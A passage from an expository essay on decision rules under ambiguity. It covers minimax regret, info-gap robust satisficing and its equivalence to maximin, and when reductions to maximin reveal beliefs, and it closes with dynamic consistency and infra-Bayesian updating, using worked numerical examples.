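The chooser switches to y. The new option raises the offset for state 2 from 5 to 12, which hurts x more because x pays nothing there. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the chooser takes the new option. Fixed offsets would give x and y the same scores on both menus, so minimax regret has no representation across all problems, even with offsets. (The example assumes that the chooser must take one option outright. If mixtures were possible, the best one would be 40% x and 60%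 z, and z would not be irrelevant.)

Pairwise choices based on regret can even form a cycle, as Anderson and Zachary show with three options and three scenarios. Suppose the payoffs are (4, 1, 1) for j, (2, 2, 2) for k and (3, 0, 3) for m. Between j and k, the largest regrets are 1 for j and 2 for k, so the chooser takes j. The chooser also takes k over m and m over j, again because the largest regret is 1 for the chosen option and 2 for the other.

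Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for a contract could exploit minimax regret. They prove that if an option is strictly the best in some scenario, adding one other option can make it the minimax regret choice. The added option does extremely well in that scenario and very badly in the others. Every existing option then has a large regret in that scenario, but the favoured one has the smallest. A firm could therefore help its preferred bid win by submitting a second bid that it has no wish to build. When Anderson and Zachary wrote, Britain's National Grid used minimax regret as part of its annual process for deciding which network projects to start.

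Withdrawing an option that minimax regret would not select can change its choice, even when nobody is cheating. In another example, a planner can choose any combination of three projects, and the cost of a combination is the sum of its projects' costs. Minimax regret selects project Y alone when all three are available, but selects X and Y together if project Z is withdrawn. Although the rule doesn't select Z when it is available, Z makes a cheaper combination possible in one scenario, which increases the regret of building X and Y.

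Measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one makes it less sensitive to extreme bids, but adding z still moves the choice from x to y. Anderson and Zachary also prove a more general result for decisions with at least three options. If a rule minimises a continuous function of the regrets, never treats a larger regret as an improvement, and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must amount to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities. The offsets are harmless under such a rule because, once averaged, they subtract the same amount from every option's score.

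Someone who wants minimax regret therefore has to accept a weaker principle than independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, gives axioms for the rule and treats violations of independence as the sign that a person perceives ambiguity. Two of his axioms keep part of the principle. In Halpern and Leung's version, the ranking of two actions can't depend on the menu if each action gives the same result in every state. The ranking of any two actions also can't change when someone adds an option that is not strictly the best in any state. For instance, if the chooser could also have an option that gives 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, they would take it, but they would still rank x above y.

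However, minimax regret satisfies a principle that maximin violates. If the chooser mixes every action on the menu with the same third action in the same proportion, all regrets shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Under maximin, mixing can reverse a ranking, as it did for the bets on red and black in Ellsberg's urn. Expected utility satisfies both principles, but it requires a prior.

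### Does regret do better on average?

Anderson and Zachary compared minimax cost, which chooses the option with the lowest worst-case cost, with minimax regret on random problems with two scenarios and three options. They drew each of the six costs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and measured the chosen option's average cost over the two scenarios. Minimax cost gave a mean of 12/35, or 0.3429, and minimax regret gave 0.3286 in simulation. Choosing at random would give 0.5, and choosing the option with the lowest average cost would give the best possible result, 0.325. Minimax regret thus removes about four-fifths of the gap between minimax cost and the best possible result.

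This supports regret only by a standard that gives the scenarios equal weight, a judgement that users of either rule are trying to avoid. Minimax cost would do best by definition if the standard were worst-case cost. The independent draws also leave out much of what matters in planning, such as a scenario that is bad for every option, where regret should help more, or a rival who adds an option to influence the result.

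Under either rule, the planner must still choose the scenarios carefully. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner sets n continuous quantities and the costs are well behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A planner setting a single capacity would therefore get the same answer from just two of the listed scenarios, however long the list. They conclude that the planner often replaces arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

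### Weighted regret

Minimax regret gives every hypothesis in Θ full influence. Halpern and Leung propose giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying its expected regret by that weight before taking the maximum. When their rule is written in worst-case form, each hypothesis has a multiplier as well as an offset.

In their example, a robot falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall breaks either one cupcake or ten, and the client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten.

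| Option | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret, equal weights | Largest regret, weight 0.39 on ten broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 3,900 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check the cakes | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights, the robot checks the cakes. Suppose a passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 are intact. The probability of that is 0.9 if one cake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Halpern and Leung give the first hypothesis, which makes the report more probable, a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. The robot now continues. Without weights, updating each hypothesis separately would leave all the regrets unchanged, and the robot would still stop to check.

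If all the weights are 1, the rule is ordinary minimax regret, and if only one distribution has a positive weight, it is expected utility maximisation. The weighted rule's choice can still depend on which other options are on the menu. With equal weights, adding a gamble with twice the stakes of continuing would make the robot continue, although it would not take the gamble.

### Good enough over the widest range of error

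The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory for people who have an estimate but don't know how wrong it might be. Under its rule, which he calls robust satisficing, they choose the action that stays acceptable over the widest range of error around the estimate.

Suppose a company expects to sell 10,000 units and can build one of two factories. Factory A would earn 20 if the estimate is right, and 3 less for every thousand units by which demand falls short. Factory B would earn 15 if the estimate is right, and 1 less for every thousand units of shortfall. Both would earn more if demand were higher than expected.

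| Largest error, in thousands of units | A's lowest earnings | B's lowest earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 17 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 |

If the company needs to earn 14, A is good enough for errors of up to 2,000 units and B for errors of up to 1,000, so the company builds A. If it needs only 12, B is good enough for errors of up to 3,000 and A for errors of up to about 2,700, so it builds B. Raising the requirement never increases robustness. If the company insists on 20, which is what A would earn if the estimate were exactly right, it has no protection against error.

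Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, proves that this is a maximin problem:

1. Let the chooser pick both an action a and an error size h.
2. Let an adversary pick any value of the unknown quantity within h of the estimate.
3. Pay the chooser h if the action meets the requirement at that value, and minus infinity if it doesn't.
4. The worst case is then h if the action meets the requirement throughout the range, and minus infinity otherwise.
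5. The highest worst case for a given action is its robustness, and the action with the highest robustness is the info-gap choice.

When the company needs 14, the pair (A, 2) scores 2, (B, 1) scores 1, and (A, 3) scores minus infinity.

An equivalent form keeps the original menu and a fixed set of states. Each action's score is the distance from the estimate to the nearest value at which the action fails. This score is a minimum over all possible values, with the distance as an offset and pass or fail in place of utility. The two factories again score 2 and 1.

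### Is info-gap theory just maximin?

Sniedovich calls such rules maximin models "in disguise" and counts info-gap robustness among them. Ben-Haim denied this, and he and Lior Davidovitch published an argument against it in 2008. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, they wrongly assumed that a maximin model must treat the error size as a fixed number. In Sniedovich's proof, the chooser picks the error size. The steps above are easy to verify, so he is right on the mathematical question.

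In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim accepts a "modeller's equivalence". An observer who sees a robust satisficer's choice can always find an error size for which maximin over earnings would pick the same action. One such size is the chosen action's robustness, because at that size the action still meets the earnings requirement, while any less robust action can fall below it.

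This reduction works only one problem at a time, because the error size that makes maximin match robust satisficing depends on the options being compared. Suppose the company still needs 14 and compares B with a sure 13.5. Robust satisficing picks B, since 13.5 is never enough, but maximin picks B only if the error size is at most 1.5. Now suppose the company compares A with a third factory that earns 40 at the estimate and 14 less per thousand. Robust satisficing picks A, but maximin picks A only if the error size is at least about 1.8, so no fixed error size gives both choices.

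Ben-Haim's main reply is that the two rules can lead the same person to different choices. Suppose the company thinks demand could fall short by up to 3,000 units and needs to earn 14. Maximin picks B because B guarantees 12 and A only 11, though neither amount is enough. Robust satisficing picks A because A earns 14 whenever demand is at least 8,000, while B does so only when demand is at least 9,000. A is therefore at least as likely to succeed whatever the probability distribution of demand, which makes it the better choice for a company that would go bankrupt below 14.

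His paper extends this to cases where the probabilities depend on the action. He proves that the more robust of two actions is also the more likely to succeed if two conditions hold: performance only rises or only falls as a single unknown quantity increases, and the info-gap model is "coherent" with the true probabilities. Coherence roughly means that the model of error reflects how the probabilities change from one action to another. Someone who doesn't know the probabilities can't check whether a model is coherent. Ben-Haim suggests that competition would favour people and animals whose models happen to be coherent, but this is little help to a company making a single decision.

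Sniedovich also objects that info-gap robustness is a local measure, centred on an estimate that may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. This objection applies whatever the rule is called. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* identifies info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, an older measure of how far a quantity can move from a given value before something fails. Suppose the unknown quantity could be anything from 0 to 100 and the estimate is 10. One plan fails only between 10.5 and 11, and another succeeds only between 5 and 15. The first plan has a robustness of 0.5 and the second of 5, so the second ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though it fails across 90% of the range.

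*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), a polemical page on Sniedovich's website, adds that the theory takes the "good enough" level as given. Setting that level is often the hardest part of the decision, since a higher requirement means less robustness. Ben-Haim's method can help if the company calculates each factory's robustness for many requirements before choosing one. The company would learn that A is more robust for requirements above 12.5 and B for those below, and could then decide whether it needs more or less than 12.5.

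The equivalence with maximin gives info-gap users access to decades of results and methods for solving worst-case problems. The separate formulation is useful because a robust satisficer has to specify what result they need, whereas a maximin chooser has to specify how wrong the estimate could be. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* reproduces an abstract in which Ben-Haim and two co-authors apply the idea to central banks, which often want to keep variables within specified bounds. A bank with an inflation target knows what result it needs, but may have little idea how wrong its economic model is.

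## Does the reduction show anything, or does it only relabel choices?

Ben-Haim's "modeller's equivalence" and Kosoy's set Θ_t share a weakness. In both, an observer sees which action the other rule picked and then finds hypotheses that make maximin pick it too. A critic can object that this much freedom would let the observer make almost any choice, sensible or not, look like maximin, so we learn nothing about the rule from a successful reduction.

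### Almost any choice is best under some prior

The critic is right about finite problems, and a single prior is enough to show it. If no mixture of the available actions beats action a in every state, then a has the highest expected utility under some prior, and maximin over that one prior also picks a.

The proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. For mixtures m of finitely many actions and a closed, convex set Θ, the theorem is

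max over m of min over μ in Θ of E_μ[U(m)] = min over μ in Θ of max over m of E_μ[U(m)].

The result is the same whether the chooser or the adversary commits first. On the left, the chooser commits to a mixture and then faces the worst distribution for that mixture. On the right, the adversary commits to a distribution and the chooser responds.

Now let Θ contain every distribution, and subtract a's utility in each state from every action's utility in that state. By assumption, each mixture now has utility of at most 0 in some state, so the left side is at most 0. It is exactly 0 because a now yields 0 in every state. The right side must then also be 0, so there is a distribution under which no mixture has higher expected utility than a, and this is the prior we wanted.

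The condition is very weak. Someone who takes (10, 0) when (10, 1) is available gets 1 less in state 2 and gains nothing in state 1, but the choice still meets the condition because no mixture pays more than 10 in state 1. The choice maximizes expected payoff under a prior that makes state 1 certain.

A close relative of this result in statistics is the complete class theorem. There, an action is a procedure for turning data into a decision, and a state is a possible truth about where the data come from. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is one that is best under some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treated the finite case. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete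 class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that a person who follows Wald's approach under ambiguity may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if she maximised it, even when her rule is minimax.

Chu and Halpern's work shows that representing a rule as a form of expected utility may reveal little about the rule. They generalise expected utility by allowing other operations to replace addition and multiplication, and another ordering to replace the usual ordering of the results. Some replacements are illuminating. For instance, if taking the minimum replaces addition, the "expected utility" of an action is the utility of its worst outcome, and the rule is maximin. But their general proof defines the operations so that the "expected utility" of an action is the list of its utilities in each state, then orders these lists by copying the original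 rule's ranking. Almost every decision rule has a representation of this kind, provided that it ranks actions with constant results by their utility. Chu and Halpern acknowledge that the representation is compact only if the operations have a compact description.

### From maximin back to a single prior

The reduction also works in the other direction, because the maximin mixture is a best choice for a Bayesian with the least favourable prior. This prior, ν, is the distribution in Θ against which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. Let m* be the maximin mixture and v its guaranteed expected utility. By the minimax theorem, v is also the highest expected utility that any mixture can achieve under ν. Since m* achieves at least v under every distribution in Θ, including ν, no mixture does better than m* under ν.

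Everything here depends on mixing. Suppose there are two equally simple bets and a safe option.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Worst case | Prior ½ on state 1 | Prior 0.6 on state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| y | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| z | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Half y, half z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the chooser must take x, y or z outright and allows every distribution, maximin picks x, although no prior supports it, as the third section showed with the same payoffs. If the chooser may toss a coin, maximin picks the even mix, which guarantees 5. The least favourable prior is ½. A Bayesian with that prior counts the mix among the best choices but rates y alone just as highly, and so has no reason to toss the coin. At any other prior, the mix isn't among the best choices.

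This gives Kosoy's argument some content, despite the triviality objection. When t is above 0.6, a Hurwicz chooser who can't randomise also picks x, which no single prior supports, yet Kosoy's construction still gives a probability set for which x is the maximin choice. The same isn't always possible for minimax regret. In the previous section, minimax regret picked an option worth (9, 3), which maximin doesn't pick under any probability set. The single-prior argument doesn't cover that option, because a mix of 60% of (16, 0) and 40% of (0, 12) yields (9.6, 4.8), which is better in both states. A one-problem reduction can therefore fail when the chooser can't randomise, so the fact that it never fails for the Hurwicz rule reflects a property of that rule.

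### Is maximin just expected utility with a pessimistic prior?

When the chooser can mix options, the least favourable prior makes this description accurate for any single choice. The usual reply is that this prior is derived from the decision problem and is not a belief the chooser already held. Suppose the prize for z rises from 10 to 40. The maximin mixture is now 80% y and 20% z, which yields 8 in both states. The probability of state 1 under the least favourable prior rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although nobody has learned anything about the states. Someone who held this prior as a belief would have to think state 2 less likely because it now pays more.

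Aradillas Fernández, Blanchet and colleagues (2024), in *ϵ-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems via the Hedge Algorithm*, compute maximin mixtures (in terms of losses) without starting from a prior over the states. The algorithm gives every action equal weight, finds the state that is worst for the current mixture, shifts weight towards the actions that do well in that state, and repeats. With three actions, utilities between 0 and 10, and a tolerance of 0.1, their bound guarantees an answer after about 22,000 rounds. After the last round, the share of rounds in which each state was the worst approximates the least favourable prior.

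Preferences distinguish the two views more sharply than choices from one menu do. Adding 1 to y and z in every state gives (11, 1) and (1, 11). Under maximin, each of these is worth 1, so both rank below the even mix of the original bets, which is worth 5. No prior produces this ranking, because under every prior the mix is worth 5 and the expected utilities of the two improved bets average 6, so at least one of them is worth 6 or more.

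An observer can instead keep a single prior and change the chooser's utility function, as the entropic rule allows. With the curved utility 1 − exp(−kU), k = 0.1 and a prior of ½, action x is worth 0.330, while y, z and any mix of the two are worth 0.316, so a Bayesian with this utility function would choose x. Anderson and Zachary note that as k grows, this Bayesian approaches maximin over outcomes for any prior that gives every state positive probability. The claim that an action has no supporting prior is therefore meaningful only if the utilities are held fixed.

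### What would make a reduction informative?

Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that a representation theorem gives a convenient redescription of behaviour but does not explain it. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods, in which Blaise must choose between a secular life and one of several faiths.

| Choice | The god of faith 1 exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
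|---|---|---|---|
| Faith 1 | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Suppose there are 30 faiths and Blaise knows nothing that favours one over another. Under the Hurwicz rule with t = 0.8, each faith scores −7 and secular life −8, so he picks a faith, say the first. In Kosoy's construction, he must give the first god a probability of at least 20%. Even a single prior that makes the first faith better than secular life must give that god more than 5%. Blaise could have picked any of the other 29 faiths for the same reason, but 30 gods can't each have a probability above 5%. Nehring has Blaise realise that he would be choosing on "an idly inflated hope".

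Every other probability set that treats the gods alike has the same problem. Under such a set, all the faiths have the same maximin score, and a faith picked at random scores at least as high. But secular life is better than a random faith in every state. It yields −10 rather than about −10.3 if one of the gods exists, and 0 rather than −1 if none does. Maximin would therefore choose secular life. Any set that reproduces Blaise's choice has to favour one god, although his evidence doesn't.

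A reduction avoids this criticism when something other than the choice determines the set of hypotheses. Two signs of this are that the same set works for many menus and that it doesn't change with the utility function. The reductions so far differ a great deal in both respects.

| Reduction to a worst-case rule | Same hypotheses for every menu? | Same for every utility function? | What fixes them |
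|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting prior | No | No | The choice itself |
| Hurwicz rule, Kosoy's set | No | No | Θ, t and the winner's best case |
| Minimax regret, with offsets | No | No | The best available utility under each hypothesis |
| Hurwicz rule, one unknown quantity, t at least ½ | Yes | Yes | Θ and t |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | The known distribution and β |

The reductions in the last two rows can be used to predict choices. If an observer learns that a bettor on Ellsberg's urn behaves like a maximin chooser who assumes it holds between 18 and 42 black balls, the observer can work out how the bettor will rank every other bet on the urn. Finding a prior that supports one choice doesn't help predict the next, because the observer can pick a different prior for each.

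A set that serves only one problem may still be informative if its description is short. An observer who can use any set can fit any choice that passes the weak condition above, but there are few short descriptions, and most choices in a complicated problem won't match any of them. Kosoy makes this kind of claim when she defends her reduction as "cheap".

### Does a simplicity prior stay simple?

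An infra-Bayesian agent has many probability sets Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. It takes the worst case within each set and then averages the results:

score of a = sum over i of wᵢ · min over μ in Θᵢ of E_μ[U(a)].

A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis whose shortest description takes n bits a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Kosoy claimed, with conditions, that the reduction turns one such prior into another. She said Hurwicz and maximin agents are essentially equivalent if the utility function has a short description and t isn't too small. A small t gives a narrower prior, and a complicated utility function gives a "rather biased" one.

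She didn't spell out the argument, but we can reconstruct one. If we replace each Θᵢ with tΘᵢ + (1 − t)μᵢ*, where μᵢ* is a most favourable distribution in Θᵢ, the worst case over the new set splits into a part from Θᵢ and a part from μᵢ*. The agent would therefore get the same score by keeping Θᵢ at t times its old weight and adding a hypothesis that contains only μᵢ*, with weight (1 − t)wᵢ.

The old hypotheses therefore lose log₂(1/t) bits. They lose one bit at t = ½ and about ten at t = 0.001, and they disappear at t = 0.

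The utility function enters through the new hypotheses. One can describe μᵢ* by describing Θᵢ and adding instructions for finding its most favourable member. These instructions must include the utility function. If they take 10 bits, a simplicity prior would already give μᵢ* at least about a thousandth of the weight of Θᵢ, so the new weight is at most about a thousand times too high. If they take 100 bits, the factor could be about 10³⁰. The agent then puts great weight on distributions that are complicated by its own standard, only because they suit its goals.

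"Equivalent" here describes the weights, not the choices. In the three-state example from the second section, replacing Θ with Θ_t at t = 0.7 took only half a bit from the original hypothesis, but it switched the maximin choice from h to f.

The reconstruction may have a gap, because the most favourable distribution in each Θᵢ depends on the action, and it isn't obvious which action to use. It can fail on the natural reading, which is to transform each hypothesis by itself, using the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. Suppose t = ½ and the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Hypothesis A allows every distribution over states 1 and 2, and hypothesis B makes state 3 certain.

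| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Hurwicz score | Maximin, A's best case taken for f | Maximin, A's best case taken for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Under hypothesis A alone, the Hurwicz rule scores f at 5 and g at 4, so the best case for A would be state 1. But when both hypotheses are considered, the Hurwicz agent picks g. The maximin agent makes the same choice only if A's best case is state 2, which favours g.

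So μᵢ* has to be the best case for a*, the action that is optimal for the whole prior. The proof then works as before, because the inequality between the two scores holds for each hypothesis and therefore for their weighted average. But each new hypothesis depends on all the others. If g's payoff in state 3 were less than 1, the agent would pick f, and its hypothesis about states 1 and 2 would have to change even though nothing about those states had changed.

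This dependence adds little to the description length of the hypotheses. The instructions for finding a* consist of the utility function, t and a definition of the original prior, and they are the same for every hypothesis, so they add a fixed number of bits. Kosoy's claim still holds if that number is small. However, carrying out the instructions means solving the agent's entire planning problem. If the prior also penalises hypotheses that take long to compute, it may penalise the new ones heavily. If the prior is uncomputable, as Ray Solomonoff's simplicity prior is, there may be no program that finds a*.

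### What can choices reveal about beliefs?

Action f pays 10 in state 1 only, action g pays 10 in state 2 only, and action h pays 2 in all three states. An observer who sees someone choose f over h learns very little, because all four choosers below would make that choice.

| Chooser | f or h? | g or h? | Half f and half g, or h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz, t = 0.7, every distribution | f | g | h |
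| Maximin, state 1 at least 0.3 | f | h | h |
| Maximin, states 1 and 2 at least 0.3 each | f | g | the mix |
| Bayesian, one third on each state | f | g | the mix |

The other two menus separate the moderate chooser with a wide set from both pessimists with narrower ones, and the third menu is the hedging test again. To tell the last two rows apart, the observer can ask what sure amount each chooser finds as good as f, and what amount is as good as the reverse bet (0, 10, 10). A Bayesian's answers add up to 10 whatever the prior, but the maximin chooser values each bet at 3. For a Hurwicz chooser whose probabilities for state 1 cover a range of width d, the two amounts add up to

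10 · (1 − (2t − 1)d).

This sum determines the product of (2t − 1) and d, but neither factor alone. As the third section showed, if only one quantity is unknown and t is at least ½, no menu of bets on that quantity can distinguish a cautious bettor from an uncertain one. The observer therefore needs information besides the bettor's choices. For example, an experimenter could tell the bettor that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the bettor believes this and doesn't narrow the range further, d is 0.2, and a total of 9.2 implies that t is 0.7.

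How the observer presents the menus also matters. The maximin chooser from the earlier example prefers a sure 5 to (11, 1) and to (1, 11). Suppose a fair coin decides which comparison to offer. A chooser who plans before the toss can plan to take the bet either way, which gives an expected utility of 6 in both states. So the chooser takes the bets and looks like a Bayesian with a prior of ½.

The same difficulty arises in financial markets. An investor who dislikes ambiguity may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of known prices, which no expected utility maximiser would do. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that an outside observer can't distinguish such investors from expected utility maximisers by their investments if they trade through limit orders, which commit them in advance to buying or selling at certain prices.

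*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses advance commitment to test the theories themselves. It cites Lo's (2000) result that no single choice can reveal a violation of Savage's axioms unless the observer restricts what the person's preferences may be. In the experiment, one urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and a second held 100 balls, each either green or yellow, in unknown proportions. Subjects could win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow. Before the experimenters drew two balls from the second urn, replacing each, subjects had to state how they would bet after each possible result.

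The draws let a subject hedge by planning to bet on green after "green, then yellow" and on yellow after "yellow, then green". The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so in these cases the subject wins half the time. Betting on white wins only 49% of the time. Planning to bet on white after both mixed results is therefore a mistake under maximin, expected utility, and any other rule that never picks a dominated plan. Yet 17 of the 27 subjects planned to do this, and 18 in all chose a dominated plan. The other nine chose plans that are best under some prior.

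Of those 17 subjects, 15 said they would also have bet on white without the draws, which is the standard Ellsberg choice. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that both choices have the same motive. If so, a probability set can reproduce the usual Ellsberg choices without describing why people make them. The evidence is limited, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of dominated plans runs from 46% to 83%, and some subjects may not have noticed the hedge.

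## Does the reduction hold when an agent updates and acts over time?

The reductions so far treat a decision as a single choice, but most agents observe something, act, and observe again. Such an agent can choose a complete policy at the start or reconsider after each observation. Both methods lead to the same behaviour for an expected utility maximiser who updates by Bayes' rule, but they may not for an agent that uses maximin or a rule that reduces to it.

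### A bet that changes after the draw

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the bettor wins $100. Otherwise, the bettor guesses red or black and wins $100 if the guess is right.

Before the draw, a plan to name black is a bet on "black or yellow", and a plan to name red is a bet on "red or yellow". A maximin bettor plans to name black because that guarantees at least a 2/3 chance of winning, rather than 1/3.

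Now suppose the bettor learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution in the probability set by Bayes' rule. If a fraction x of all the balls is black, the new probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + x). This is 1/3 if there are no yellow balls and 1 if there are no black ones, so naming red guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of winning. The new probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so naming black guarantees no chance of winning, and the bettor abandons the plan and names red.

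This change of mind can cost the bettor money. If utility equals money, the bettor would pay $20 after the announcement to switch from black to red. Before the draw, the bettor valued naming black at $66.67 and would have valued "switch and pay $20" at only $13.33.

Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP that a maximin policy often hedges between possible outcomes. An agent that updates each distribution separately then ignores the outcomes that didn't happen, including those that made the hedge worthwhile. For example, naming black was safe only because a yellow ball would also have won.

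### When evidence widens the set

Before the draw, the bettor knew that red had a probability of exactly 1/3. After hearing "not yellow", they know only that it lies between 1/3 and 1. In some problems every possible observation makes the probability less precise in this way, which statisticians call dilation.

For example, someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and reports only whether they match. If the second coin lands heads with probability p, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is p after a match and 1 − p after a mismatch. Since p could be anything, either report changes the fair coin's probability of heads from exactly ½ to an interval from 0 to 1. A maximin bettor can choose between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the report, the bettor prefers the bet, which has an expected value of 5. After the report, the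 bet's worst-case expected value is 0, so the bettor prefers the sure 4. This bettor would pay up to 1 not to hear the report.

Separate updating can also leave the set unchanged when it ought to shrink. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a coin whose bias lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Under each possible bias the flips are independent, so earlier flips don't change the probability of the next one. After 100 flips, the interval is still 0.25 to 0.75. The weights that Halpern and Leung put on hypotheses in their cupcake example avoid this problem, because a hypothesis loses weight when it predicts the evidence badly.

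### Committing to a plan

The simplest remedy is to choose a whole policy at the start and follow it. The bettor names black, as planned, and gets the guaranteed 2/3. But after updating, they rate black at 0 and red at 1/3, so they need some way to bind themselves to the plan. They also have to plan for everything that might happen. An agent that receives a yes-or-no observation before each of ten two-way choices has 2,046 situations to plan for, and so 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to compare.

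An agent that can't bind itself to a plan can still foresee its own changes of mind. Under consistent planning, which Halpern and Leung describe as a form of sophistication, the agent works backwards from the last choice and considers only plans that it will carry out. The bettor foresees naming red, so the best plan they can achieve is "red or yellow", with a guarantee of 1/3. That is half the original guarantee, so they would pay up to $33 for someone to make them name black.

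### Rectangular probability sets

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider looked for sets of probability distributions that prevent the reversal. Their condition, rectangularity, is that if we take the probability of each announcement from one distribution in the set, and the updated beliefs after each announcement from any others in the set, the combined distribution must also belong to the set. Halpern and Leung report Epstein and Schneider's 2003 result that a maximin chooser with such a set never reverses a plan.

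To see why, let q be the probability of "not yellow". With a rectangular set, the adversary's choice of q doesn't restrict what they can do after the announcement, so the worst case overall is the lowest value, over q, of

q × (worst case after "not yellow") + (1 − q) × (worst case after "yellow").

A plan that does better after each announcement therefore also does at least as well at the start.

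The urn's probability set isn't rectangular for this announcement. If q is the probability of "not yellow" and r is the probability of red after "not yellow", each can be anything from 1/3 to 1, but their product must be 1/3 because a third of the balls are red. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original drops that restriction and allows every pair of values in that range.

| Bet | Guaranteed chance of winning, original set | Guaranteed chance of winning, rectangular set |
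|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |

With the larger set, the bettor plans to name red from the start and does so. This consistency requires giving up the one firm fact about the urn, the probability of red, which the set now allows to be anything from 1/9 to 1.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will observe. If the agent were told whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, because it fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and leaves the split between black and yellow completely open. So a designer has to know the sequence of observations before building the set. Halpern and Leung add that beliefs often don't satisfy the condition in practice. They also cite a 1993 result by Epstein and Michel Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, only expected utility maximisers avoid reversals.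 This result doesn't rule out rectangular sets, because they guarantee consistency only for observations fixed in advance.

### Keeping the value of branches that didn't happen

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original set and changes how the agent uses it. Each hypothesis now carries an offset as well as a distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule in a form that is easy to apply. When an observation rules out some states, the agent:

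1. keeps the old probabilities of the remaining states, without scaling them up to add to 1;
2. adds to the offset whatever expected utility its policy would have earned in the states now ruled out;
3. scores each option, under each hypothesis, by the offset plus the remaining probabilities times the utilities, and takes the minimum.

The update is linear, so it creates no new corners in the set, and the agent needs to track only the hypotheses at the corners. The urn example has two of these, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. After the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, they look like this, with the $100 prize as the unit of utility.

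| Hypothesis | Offset from yellow | Remaining weight on red | Remaining weight on black | Score for red | Score for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No yellow balls | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Minimum | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Black still scores 2/3 and red still scores 1/3, so the plan does not change. Aryal and colleagues also rescale the scores so that winning nothing from this point on gets 0 and winning 1 for certain gets 1. Both conditions already hold here, so the rescaling has no effect.

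The evaluation now depends on payoffs that can no longer occur. Suppose a yellow ball would have paid some other amount, up to $100. Black then scores two thirds of that amount and red still scores $33.33, so the bettor names black if yellow would have paid more than $50, and red if it would have paid less. Two bettors with the same information and the same remaining options can therefore choose differently because of a prize that neither can win anymore. Many decision theorists object to this because they hold a view called consequentialism, which Halpern and Leung explain with Mark Machina's image of snipping off the decision tree at the current point and looking only at what remains. The agent must also remember what it would have done in the other branches, because the offset depends on it.

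Kosoy regards this dependence as an advantage in problems that contain a predictor. In her example, counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay, although a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950 before the toss.

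The offset makes the agent pay instead of refuse. After heads, the offset is $500,000 for the hypothesis that the predictor foresaw payment and 0 for the hypothesis that it foresaw refusal. Under the Nirvana trick, the prediction is always correct in the worst case, so paying scores $500,000 − $50 and refusing scores 0.

### Robust Markov decision processes

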